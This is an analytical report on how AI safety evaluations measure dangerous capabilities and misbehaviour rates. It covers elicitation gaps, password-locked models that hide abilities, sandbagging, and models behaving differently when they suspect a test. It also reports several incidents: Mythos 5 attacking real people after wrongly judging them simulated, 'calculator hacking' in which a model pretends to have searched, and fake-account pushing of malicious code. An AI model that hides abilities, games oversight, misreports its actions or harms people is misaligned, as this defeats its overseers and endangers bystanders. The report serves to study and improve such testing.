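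A trigger could be as simple as an unusual phrase that is too rare to appear in a sample of 1,000 queries. Attackers will also look for such phrases and reuse the ones that work, making them more common. Jones and colleagues studied growth in the number of queries, but not this kind of change in the queries themselves.

Harms that take many steps create a different problem. An importance weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the proposal and the original build up. If the proposal makes each token 1% more likely, its probability for a 1,000-token output is about 21,000 times the original's, and an agent may write far more than 1,000 tokens in one task.

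Testers can instead break a long task into milestones and multiply the chances of passing each one. Højmark and colleagues tested this method in 2024 and found that it underestimated the true success rate on many real-world tasks, according to a summary from MATS, a research programme. A method that used help from human experts gave even lower estimates. Skipped steps could explain the milestone result. If an agent has a one in ten chance of passing each of five milestones, the method gives a success rate of one in 100,000, but an agent that finds a route with only two of them will succeed once in 100 attempts.

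Some harms, such as deliberately weak safety research spread over many work sessions, have no single output that a judge could mark as a failure.

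## How much of a model's ability does an evaluation bring out?

A finding that a model could not do something depends on the testers' effort as well as the model's ability. A model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of time, lacked a tool that any real attacker would have, or refused because its developer trained it to. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't explain how the testers drew the ability out is a claim about only one testing configuration.

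Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do with better elicitation. A developer that puts the chance that a model has a dangerous capability at 5% because the model failed a test is assuming that this gap is small.

### What testers can vary

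Most of the examples in this table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a model that the company released in September.

| Part of elicitation | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompting | On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 out of 16 "capability flags". When the test software told the model to keep trying after it stopped early, the average was 12.61. |
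| Tools | Experts in biology and chemistry generally used a version with web search and research tools. |
| Number of attempts | Anthropic ran each model eight times on a task of designing RNA sequences. |
| Computing budget | Each of those runs had two hours and one million tokens. |
| Fine-tuning | Testers train the model further on worked examples of the task. |
| Removal of refusals | Anthropic ran several biology tests on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make a model refuse. |
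| Expert help | Specialists in virology and chemical defence guided the model through weapons scenarios. |

An evaluation can greatly understate a model's dangerous abilities if the model refuses harmful requests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates how dangerous a model is by multiplying the share of harmful requests it complies with by its accuracy on a related knowledge test. A model that complies with 5% of such requests and answers 60% of the knowledge questions correctly would score 3%. If someone removed the refusals and compliance rose to 95%, the score would rise to 57%, even though the model's knowledge hadn't changed. The higher score is the relevant one when anyone can download and retrain the model's weights. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the higher score describes what someone could get by stealing the weights or getting past the safeguards.

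Removing refusals can also weaken a model. Anthropic noticed that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. It also suspected that some weaknesses the experts found, such as a lack of original ideas, were worse in that version than in the finished model. Because it saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare experts in weapons development, but with modestly less confidence.

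Experts can rate the same model very differently. Anthropic asked its panel to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The gap might come from the scenarios they chose, their standards or their skill at using the model. A developer that had hired only the third chemist would have had reassuring evidence and no sign of a problem with it. Anthropic calls getting the most scientific help out of a model "a challenging and error-prone process", even for experienced researchers.

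### One success in a hundred attempts

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Testers who try only eight times have an 85% chance of seeing only failures. They could honestly report that the model never completed the task, even though an attacker who tried 100 times would probably succeed.

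As with repeated test runs, the attempts may not be independent. If the 2% is an average over 50 tasks, and the model always solves one task and never solves the others, more attempts would not solve any more tasks. Developers can show whether this is the case by publishing results for each task.

An attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked. A hacker can run 100 attack programs and see which one gets in, but testing 100 pathogen designs in a laboratory would take far more time and money. The number of attempts therefore matters more for claims about hacking than for claims about biology, unless the model is good at picking its own best answer.

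### How large the gap has been

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate of how much ability testers could miss. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, including better prompts, tool use, software that lets a model work in steps, and ways of picking the best of several answers. They measured each improvement by the increase in training compute that would have produced the same gain. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one, yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review included no new experiments, and because researchers are more likely to publish techniques that work, a typical attempt may achieve less.

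A model might also hide an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to do this. Each one imitated a weak model's answers unless the prompt contained a particular password, in which case it gave strong answers. Anyone who tested such a model without the password would have underrated it. Fine-tuning on a few good worked examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability, but fine-tuning without such examples was less reliable. Testers may have no good examples for tasks that no human can do well, which is where a hidden ability would be most worrying.

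More recent measurements mostly concern the computing budget. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* with the security company Irregular. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of its private hacking tasks. The models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, whereas older ones gained less.

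The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so almost any attacker could afford one. AISI cautioned that it had done too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that results from METR suggest the pattern may not hold for every kind of software task.

In July, AISI extended the work to other fields in *More compute, more capability*.

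| Test | Tokens allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro) | From 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Maths and academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | From 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
| Hacking tasks, best recent models | From 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 |
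| Health questions (HealthBench) | Usual budget | Every model levelled off |

The time horizon here is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least eight hours. The best models would have appeared to reach a quarter of that threshold when tested with 2.5 million tokens, but would have been well past it with 50 million.

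A low token budget understates a model's ability most on long tasks, because they need more tokens. These are often the tasks that matter most for a serious attack. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. One AISI test is a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

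No single correction would work for all of a developer's scores. Extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak, which may explain the health result. Newer models also gain more from it than older ones, so the gap a developer measured on last year's model is probably smaller than the gap for this year's.

The machines used to run a test can affect a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the fewest computing resources. A developer whose model scored 3 points below a threshold would need to rule out the possibility that it did so only because it had too few computing resources.

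If a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, a larger budget may not help. Anthropic found no cases when it monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz agrees that conscious sandbagging would probably come to light over time, but thinks that a model that merely lacks motivation would be harder to catch, and that this already happens to some extent. Fine-tuning, as in the password experiments, gives testers a more direct check than waiting for a model to reveal what it is doing. (Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, which affects measurements of behaviour as well as ability.)

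### Reporting how hard the testers tried

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the paper behind AISI's July results, recommends that evaluators report a model's capability as a curve over the computing budget, describe the test protocol, and control for both budget and protocol when comparing generations of models. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

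A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but the test protocol may have caused the flattening. If an agent's memory fills up after one million tokens, the next 49 million may add nothing. To deal with this, AISI gave its agents a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep track of it. A developer that reports a plateau should list the tools, prompts and training it tried at that point, and say whether any of them made the score rise again.

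Anthropic's account of its RNA-design test meets part of this standard. It gives the model version, the tools, the time, the number of tokens and the number of attempts. In a second round, each model had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports on an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure. But Anthropic changed the time, the tokens and the information together, so readers can't tell which of them helped. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the scores had levelled off.

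A developer also needs a margin for improvements after the test. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget adds the same amount, the success rate rises by about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the developer's threshold is 20%, the 15-point margin at two million tokens looks comfortable, but an attacker could reach the threshold with about 14 million tokens.

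That calculation covers only a larger budget. Better techniques could raise the whole curve, and falling prices will let more people reach its upper end. One way to choose the margin is to retest older models with current techniques and see how far their scores have risen since release. Davidson and colleagues' figures roughly indicate how large such gains can be, but they are for 2023 models and techniques.

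Existing standards cover different parts of this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge published reports. It makes a poor test easier to spot, but a developer could still report every detail of a test that used far too small a budget.

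*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores developers on whether they have shown that their elicitation matches what likely attackers could do. One company received half marks. Its policy listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but did not connect them to the efforts attackers might make. This criterion is more demanding than full disclosure, and better for a safety case, because how much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. A test with a $10 budget may be adequate for a claim about casual misuse but would be nearly worthless for a claim about a government with its own AI engineers.

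### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models fail it. The reasoning is that a model with the ability would pass, so a model that fails lacks it. Passing doesn't prove that a model has the ability, since the test usually covers only part of what an attacker would need.

Tests can reach this point, known as saturation, within months. RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks from METR. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists success rates of 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6, three models that Anthropic released within about five months. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials on a test of building attacks on the Firefox browser. Anthropic has dropped another hacking test, CyberGym, because it is saturated.

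In biology, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology on which experts averaged 0.221. It also passed Anthropic's marker of 0.80 on both longer virology tasks. Anthropic still finds it hard to say whether the model could significantly help someone with basic training make a known weapon. The company treats the model as though it could, and relies on safeguards to keep the risk low. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google and OpenAI have also warned that they could not rule out some harmful capabilities in their models. In such cases, a claim that harm is unlikely has to rest on evidence about the safeguards, because the capability tests no longer support it.

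When an evaluation brings out more of a model's ability, the model saturates the tasks sooner. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI said it had kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because, without one, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. AISI wrote in May that even with the limit, two recent models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow hacking suite, which left the upper end of their estimated horizons very uncertain. The longest task in that suite would take a person 12 hours, so unless AISI added longer ones before July, its 14-hour estimate is beyond the suite's range. Until someone writes harder tasks, evaluators in this position can either keep the limit and underestimate the model's ability, or raise it and be unable to measure the time horizon.

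### CoBench

Anthropic had to replace its saturated tests of whether a model could automate AI research. By February 2026 it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge this, an approach that METR criticised in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For the August risk report, Anthropic used a new internal test called CoBench. Each problem gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date. The model must find the root cause of a fault that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified.

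Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on CoBench, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and Model 2, the stronger model that Anthropic keeps for internal use, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff entirely would score at least 85%, and possibly much more. The 85% is Anthropic's judgement, not a score that human researchers achieved. If it is right, and if CoBench brought out Model 2's full ability, then Model 2 could not replace the research staff entirely.

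The scores also depend on Anthropic's choice to leave out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. This delays saturation but makes every model look weaker. If Mythos Preview had reliably solved 40 of 100 original problems, and Model 2 could solve those 40 too, Model 2 would have scored about 78% on the full set. The selection especially lowers Mythos Preview's score, so the 8-point gap between the two models may overstate how much Model 2 improved.

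CoBench tests whether a model can find the cause of a fault, which is only one part of research, so a model could score above 85% and still be unable to replace a researcher. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly criticizes other research benchmarks for covering narrow tasks with results that are easy to verify. CoBench is useful mainly for showing that a model can't replace a researcher, and it will lose that use if scores reach 85%.

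Anthropic gives more weight to its staff's daily experience with the models. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, because the model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored key instructions. Daily use has an advantage as elicitation because skilled people spend weeks trying to get useful work out of the model, but outsiders can't repeat it. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low in August, but with less confidence than before, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated and partly because it saw early signs that research was speeding up.

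CoBench may have an elicitation gap of its own. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it tended to run shorter investigations on the same token budget, but doubts that this had a large effect.

In AISI's software results, a tenfold increase in tokens raised performance by about 25%, which could mean a quarter of the original score or 25 percentage points. The same gain on CoBench would take Model 2 to 78.5% if the increase is relative, which is below the marker, or to 87.8% if it is in percentage points, which is just above the marker. However, Model 2 may already have had all the tokens it could use. Plotting its CoBench score against the token budget would show whether it had.

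## Do failure rates measured in tests carry over to real use?

A failure rate measured in tests carries over to real use only if the model receives similar inputs there and responds to them in the same way. This matters most for claims about propensity, meaning how often a model does something rather than whether it can. If a developer concedes that its model can hide a backdoor in code, its safety case has to rely on how often the model does so, which might be one session in ten or one in ten million. An upper confidence bound on that rate applies only to the population that testers sampled. Test inputs usually differ from what users send, and a model may also behave differently when an input looks like a test.

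### Different inputs

Developers choose many test prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its main safety benchmarks don't represent average use, because OpenAI built them around conversations its existing models were not yet handling well.

Suppose a model fails on 5% of hard prompts and 0.01% of ordinary ones. A test made up entirely of hard prompts will show a failure rate of 5%. If only one real prompt in 1,000 is hard, the rate in use is about 0.015%, more than 300 times lower. Testers who know the mix of real inputs can make this correction themselves:

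failure rate in use = sum over kinds of input of (share of use × failure rate on that kind).

A test can also give too low a failure rate if it leaves out a kind of input, and the formula can't correct for that omission.

The mix also changes over time. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several of OpenAI's ChatGPT models. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but a rate measured in March may not hold in June, even for the same model.

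### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

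A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter criterion that Anthropic used in its own audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models.

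Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in alignment tests, which look for unwanted conduct, with its behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. They found that the choice of measure matters a great deal.

| Measure | Real use | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, shown the transcript, judged it to be a test | 5.4% | At least 98.9% |
| The model's written reasoning said that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
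| The model's written reasoning discussed grading or oversight | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |

Almost anyone could have recognised these tests, since many had obvious signs such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 could have detected alignment tests far more often than it mentioned being in one, so a count of stated suspicions may miss unstated ones. Stated suspicions are also hard to classify. In an example from OpenAI, the model refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", so it is unclear what it believed.

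Telling models that they are talking to real users doesn't eliminate their suspicion that they are being tested. In the experiments of *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given this instruction still put the chance that they were in an evaluation at 15% to 55%.

### What suspicion does to a measured rate

Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 2% when it does not, and suspects one in 96% of test cases. The measured failure rate is then

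0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2% = 0.176%,

or about 0.18%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, it fails there 2% of the time, about 11 times as often. More testing would not reveal the difference. With 100,000 independent runs, the usual 95% interval would be about 0.15% to 0.20%, a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

A new model can also look safer than an old one because it suspects tests more often. If an older model had the same two failure rates but suspected a test only half the time, its measured rate would be 1.05%, six times the newer model's, although both would fail equally often in use. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

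Testers who know how often a model was suspicious can limit the possible error. Let a be the share of test cases in which it suspected a test, m the measured failure rate, and u the failure rate without suspicion. In the worst case, every failure happened in the unsuspicious cases, so

u ≤ m ÷ (1 − a).

If the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, its failure rate in the other runs could be up to 25 times the measured rate. If it suspects a test in 43% of runs, that rate could be up to 1.75 times the measured one. The same reasoning applies when a test finds no failures. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if the model was unsuspicious in only 120 of those runs, the upper bound for unsuspicious cases is 3/120, or 2.5%.

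This limit holds only if testers identify every case in which the model suspected it was being tested. If the model was silently suspicious in half of the cases they counted as unsuspicious, the possible error doubles. In its auditing research, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention a test, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

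An average rate of test awareness can also hide the scenarios where awareness is highest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. That share alone would allow the true failure rate to be only 1.4 times the measured one. But awareness rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy, which matter most to a claim about catastrophe. If it reached 90% in those scenarios, the true rate there could be ten times the measured one.

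### Measuring the change in behaviour

A model that behaves well everywhere and a model that behaves well only when it sees signs of a test will get the same results in any test that contains those signs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot distinguish the two. The argument applies whether the second model is pursuing a strategy or has learned habits that don't generalise. Researchers have to vary the signs of a test or intervene inside the model to learn anything about the difference.

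The simplest experiment is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), researchers gave models the same strategic facts with and without one sentence disclosing an alignment test. The sentence changed the judgements of models from 13 developer families. It changed both the overall level of the answers and which considerations carried weight, so a developer couldn't correct its results by adding a fixed amount to every score. However, the experiment measured reactions to an explicit announcement, and a model's own suspicion that it is being tested might have a smaller effect.

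Researchers can also make a test more realistic and see whether behaviour gets worse. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares ordinary automated audits with more realistic versions on 22 kinds of misaligned behaviour. The same judge models score both versions, and the paper gives a confidence interval for each difference. This design suits a safety case because it produces a separate correction for each kind of failure.

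Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, offers a third approach. Anthropic identified internal features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", and suppressed them during tests. According to Longterm Wiki, the model then voiced suspicion in 0% to 40% of cases, depending on the features, down from 80%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. If the unaltered model had completed 300 runs without misaligned behaviour, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 1%, the bottom of that range.

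The 9% result shows that the absence of misbehaviour in a test can depend on features linked to recognising the test. It is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in use, because nobody deploys the altered model and the alteration may have disturbed more than its ability to recognise tests. Suppressing unrelated features to the same degree would help separate the effect of reduced test recognition from that of any other disruption.

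The effect also varies with the behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing awareness made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had a limited effect on deception. Mythos Preview voiced suspicion about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. A rise in voiced suspicion is therefore poor evidence that suspicion's influence on behaviour has risen by as much.

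In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now distinguishes "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring, from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Only oversight gaming directly biases a measured failure rate.

Suspicion of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even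 when the model reasons that nothing is real. This is sensible because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage.

### Tests built from real conversations

Testers can remove most signs of a test by building it from real conversations. In the deployment simulations described earlier, OpenAI has a new model write the next reply in past conversations. Williams and colleagues evaluated the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models. On all three measures of awareness in the table above, GPT-5.2's rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real ones.

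OpenAI can also check the method's predictions against real use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for all 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the observed rates, which they measured after the release by running the same automated graders on real conversations. They made similar comparisons retrospectively for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Across the three models, the predictions were off by an average factor of 1.75.

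When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For some types of content, OpenAI also had tests built from hard prompts. On those types, simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard-prompt tests, which is little better than chance.

Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but merely repeating last year's rates could also produce a high correlation, because some misbehaviours are much more common than others. Overall, simulation was no more accurate for GPT-5.4 than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, but it did better on 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates had changed substantially. Developers most need a warning about those misbehaviours, but they can't know in advance which ones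 they will be.

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and observed 35.2, or 21 times as many. If a similar prediction had come from two cases in 100,000 simulated conversations, the 95% upper bound would have been 6.3 per 100,000, and the observed rate would still have been more than five times that bound. The bound accounts for chance in the sample but not for differences between the simulation and real use.

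Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to such differences in the software around the model. They estimate that a perfect copy of the real environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5, and say they have since fixed the main suspected cause. Until new predictions prove more accurate, a cautious developer would add a wide margin to any bound it takes from a simulation.

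Agents are harder to simulate because what they do next depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed. OpenAI uses another language model to imitate these systems' responses. At first, a third model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, records of past responses and read-only network access, that figure rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

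OpenAI later ran a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. To turn this into a forecast that others could check, OpenAI would need to state the rate it expects and publish the rate it later observes.

A forecast can match the failure rate measured after release even when both are wrong. If the graders miss half of all failures before and after release, both rates will be half the true rate.

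### How much awareness weakens an assessment

Developers accept that models' awareness of being tested weakens their tests, but argue that the tests are only part of their evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists, as one limitation of its argument, the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes. The report gives four reasons for thinking severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely. Only one rests directly on the alignment assessment of the models in question, and the others concern experience with earlier models and with the training process.

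The argument is reasonable up to a point, because the other three reasons would still provide some support if the alignment tests turned out to be worthless. But experience with earlier models comes partly from tests that those models may also have recognised, so awareness of being tested could weaken more than one reason. The argument also supports only an overall rating, not a specific failure rate that comes from the tests alone.

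Outside evaluators have given the tests less weight. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, the news site Forkast reported. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to the newsletter Transformer. This conclusion makes more sense if the model also suspected a test without saying so, or if its suspicion was concentrated in the scenarios where it had most reason to misbehave. Otherwise it may seem too strong, because the simple formula above would allow an error of only a factor of about 1.7 at that level of awareness.

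Cheema criticises Mythos 5.2 because Anthropic reports how often the model is aware of being tested but gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes its behaviour. Anthropic could respond by publishing failure rates for each kind of misbehaviour, with and without the awareness suppressed, along with the number of runs. Readers could then judge how far to adjust the results.

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and knew of some minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed. It still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, partly because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has no such record of public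 use for it.

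## Can the probability of a whole safety argument be calculated?

A probability for a whole safety argument is easy to calculate, but experts have to guess most of the inputs, and the result depends heavily on how the parts of the argument are related. In one published example, three sub-claims each have 80% to 90% confidence, and confidence in the conclusion ranges from 55% to 99.7% depending on the formula used to combine them. The calculation is more useful for finding the weak parts of an argument than for distinguishing a risk of one in 1,000 from one in a million.

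### Five claims at 95%

A safety case might argue that a model gives hackers no meaningful help with any of five kinds of attack, with a separate sub-claim for each kind. If the developer is 95% confident in each sub-claim and the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With 20 such sub-claims, it would be about 36%.

The five sub-claims are probably not independent, because they all assume that the tests brought out the model's full ability. Suppose there is a 96% chance that the tests did so. If they did, each sub-claim is 99% likely to be true, and if they did not, all five are false. Each sub-claim still has about a 95% chance of being true, but the chance that all five are true is now 0.96 × 0.99⁵, or 91%. Without any information about dependence, the developer can say only that this chance lies between 75%, if no two sub-claims are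 ever false together, and 95%, if they are all false together or not at all.

In that example, multiplying made the argument look weaker than it was. Multiplying makes an argument look stronger than it is when several lines of evidence, each enough on its own to support the same claim, share an assumption. Two independent lines at 95% would both be wrong only 0.25% of the time. If both rest on the assumption about the tests, they will both be wrong at least 4% of the time, or 16 times as often.

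Even if correct, the 77% figure would be the probability that the argument holds, not the probability that the model is safe. A model may be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong.

### Assurance 2.0 and a cyber safety case

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, sets out a method of the same name for building and judging safety cases. Assessors first check the logic of the case: each claim must follow from its sub-claims together with a "side-claim", which states the conditions under which the step is valid. They then look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt any part of the case, and the developer must answer each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Assessors put numbers on their confidence only after these steps.

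*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the method to a template for arguing that a model cannot assist cyber misuse. Feakins and colleagues criticise that template for backing its claim about novel attacks with evidence but no reasoning. Barrett and colleagues added some reasoning, in which the company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Their confidence figures are purely illustrative.

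| Step | Confidence in the step, given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
| The company takes the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% |

A seventh figure, 80%, is the confidence that the three steps follow one another without delay. Multiplying all seven gives 17%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which total 150%, so it leaves no confidence. To reach 95% overall by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, which make up a small fragment of a full safety case.

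To get less arbitrary inputs, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, then revise them after seeing a summary of the group's answers. Their experts were 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 past forecasting questions, this panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus, although it gave less extreme probabilities. The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template would prove justified. Its estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the eighth, that a model schemes to get around the testers' fine-tuning.

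When the researchers ran the panel ten times, its answers typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. But the panel's 50 members are copies of one model and are likely to make the same mistakes, so this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The final average also gives more weight to panellists who changed their estimates least between rounds, who could as easily be stubborn as knowledgeable. The researchers expect human experts to do this work for now, alone or with AI help.

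They also propose an order for tackling defeaters. Developers should start with those that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that would force the largest redesign, and rank the rest by a score:

(probability that the defeater is justified + gain in confidence from refuting it) ÷ effort to investigate it.

Developers can weight the three terms as they like. With equal weights, evidence that past attacks went unnoticed for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6, or 1.38. Evidence that managers would resist a shutdown scores 0.85, so the detection problem comes first. That order seems right, but the formula can also put a defeater first when it makes no difference to confidence. If such a defeater were 90% likely to be justified and took the same effort as the detection problem, it would score 1.5. Multiplying the first two terms instead of adding them would avoid this.

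Some parts of the case could not be quantified. The method requires an assessment of how likely monitoring is to miss a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, but nobody can know this. Another part depends on predicting whether executives under pressure would switch off a profitable product. The three steps in the table may also share a budget and a team, so they could fail together. Barrett and colleagues concluded that confidence in a complete case could easily come out near zero, and that the totals are useful for comparing versions of an argument but not as absolute values.

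### One set of confidences, many answers

Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method, have since reached a similar view of their original formulas. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) no longer recommends multiplying confidences or adding doubts as a general rule. It advises assessors to choose a formula based on why the argument has several sub-claims. This table shows most of their options for three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

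| How the sub-claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using the chance of each step given the earlier ones | 76% |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
| All address the same doubts | Take the highest | 90% |
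| Each removes doubts independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

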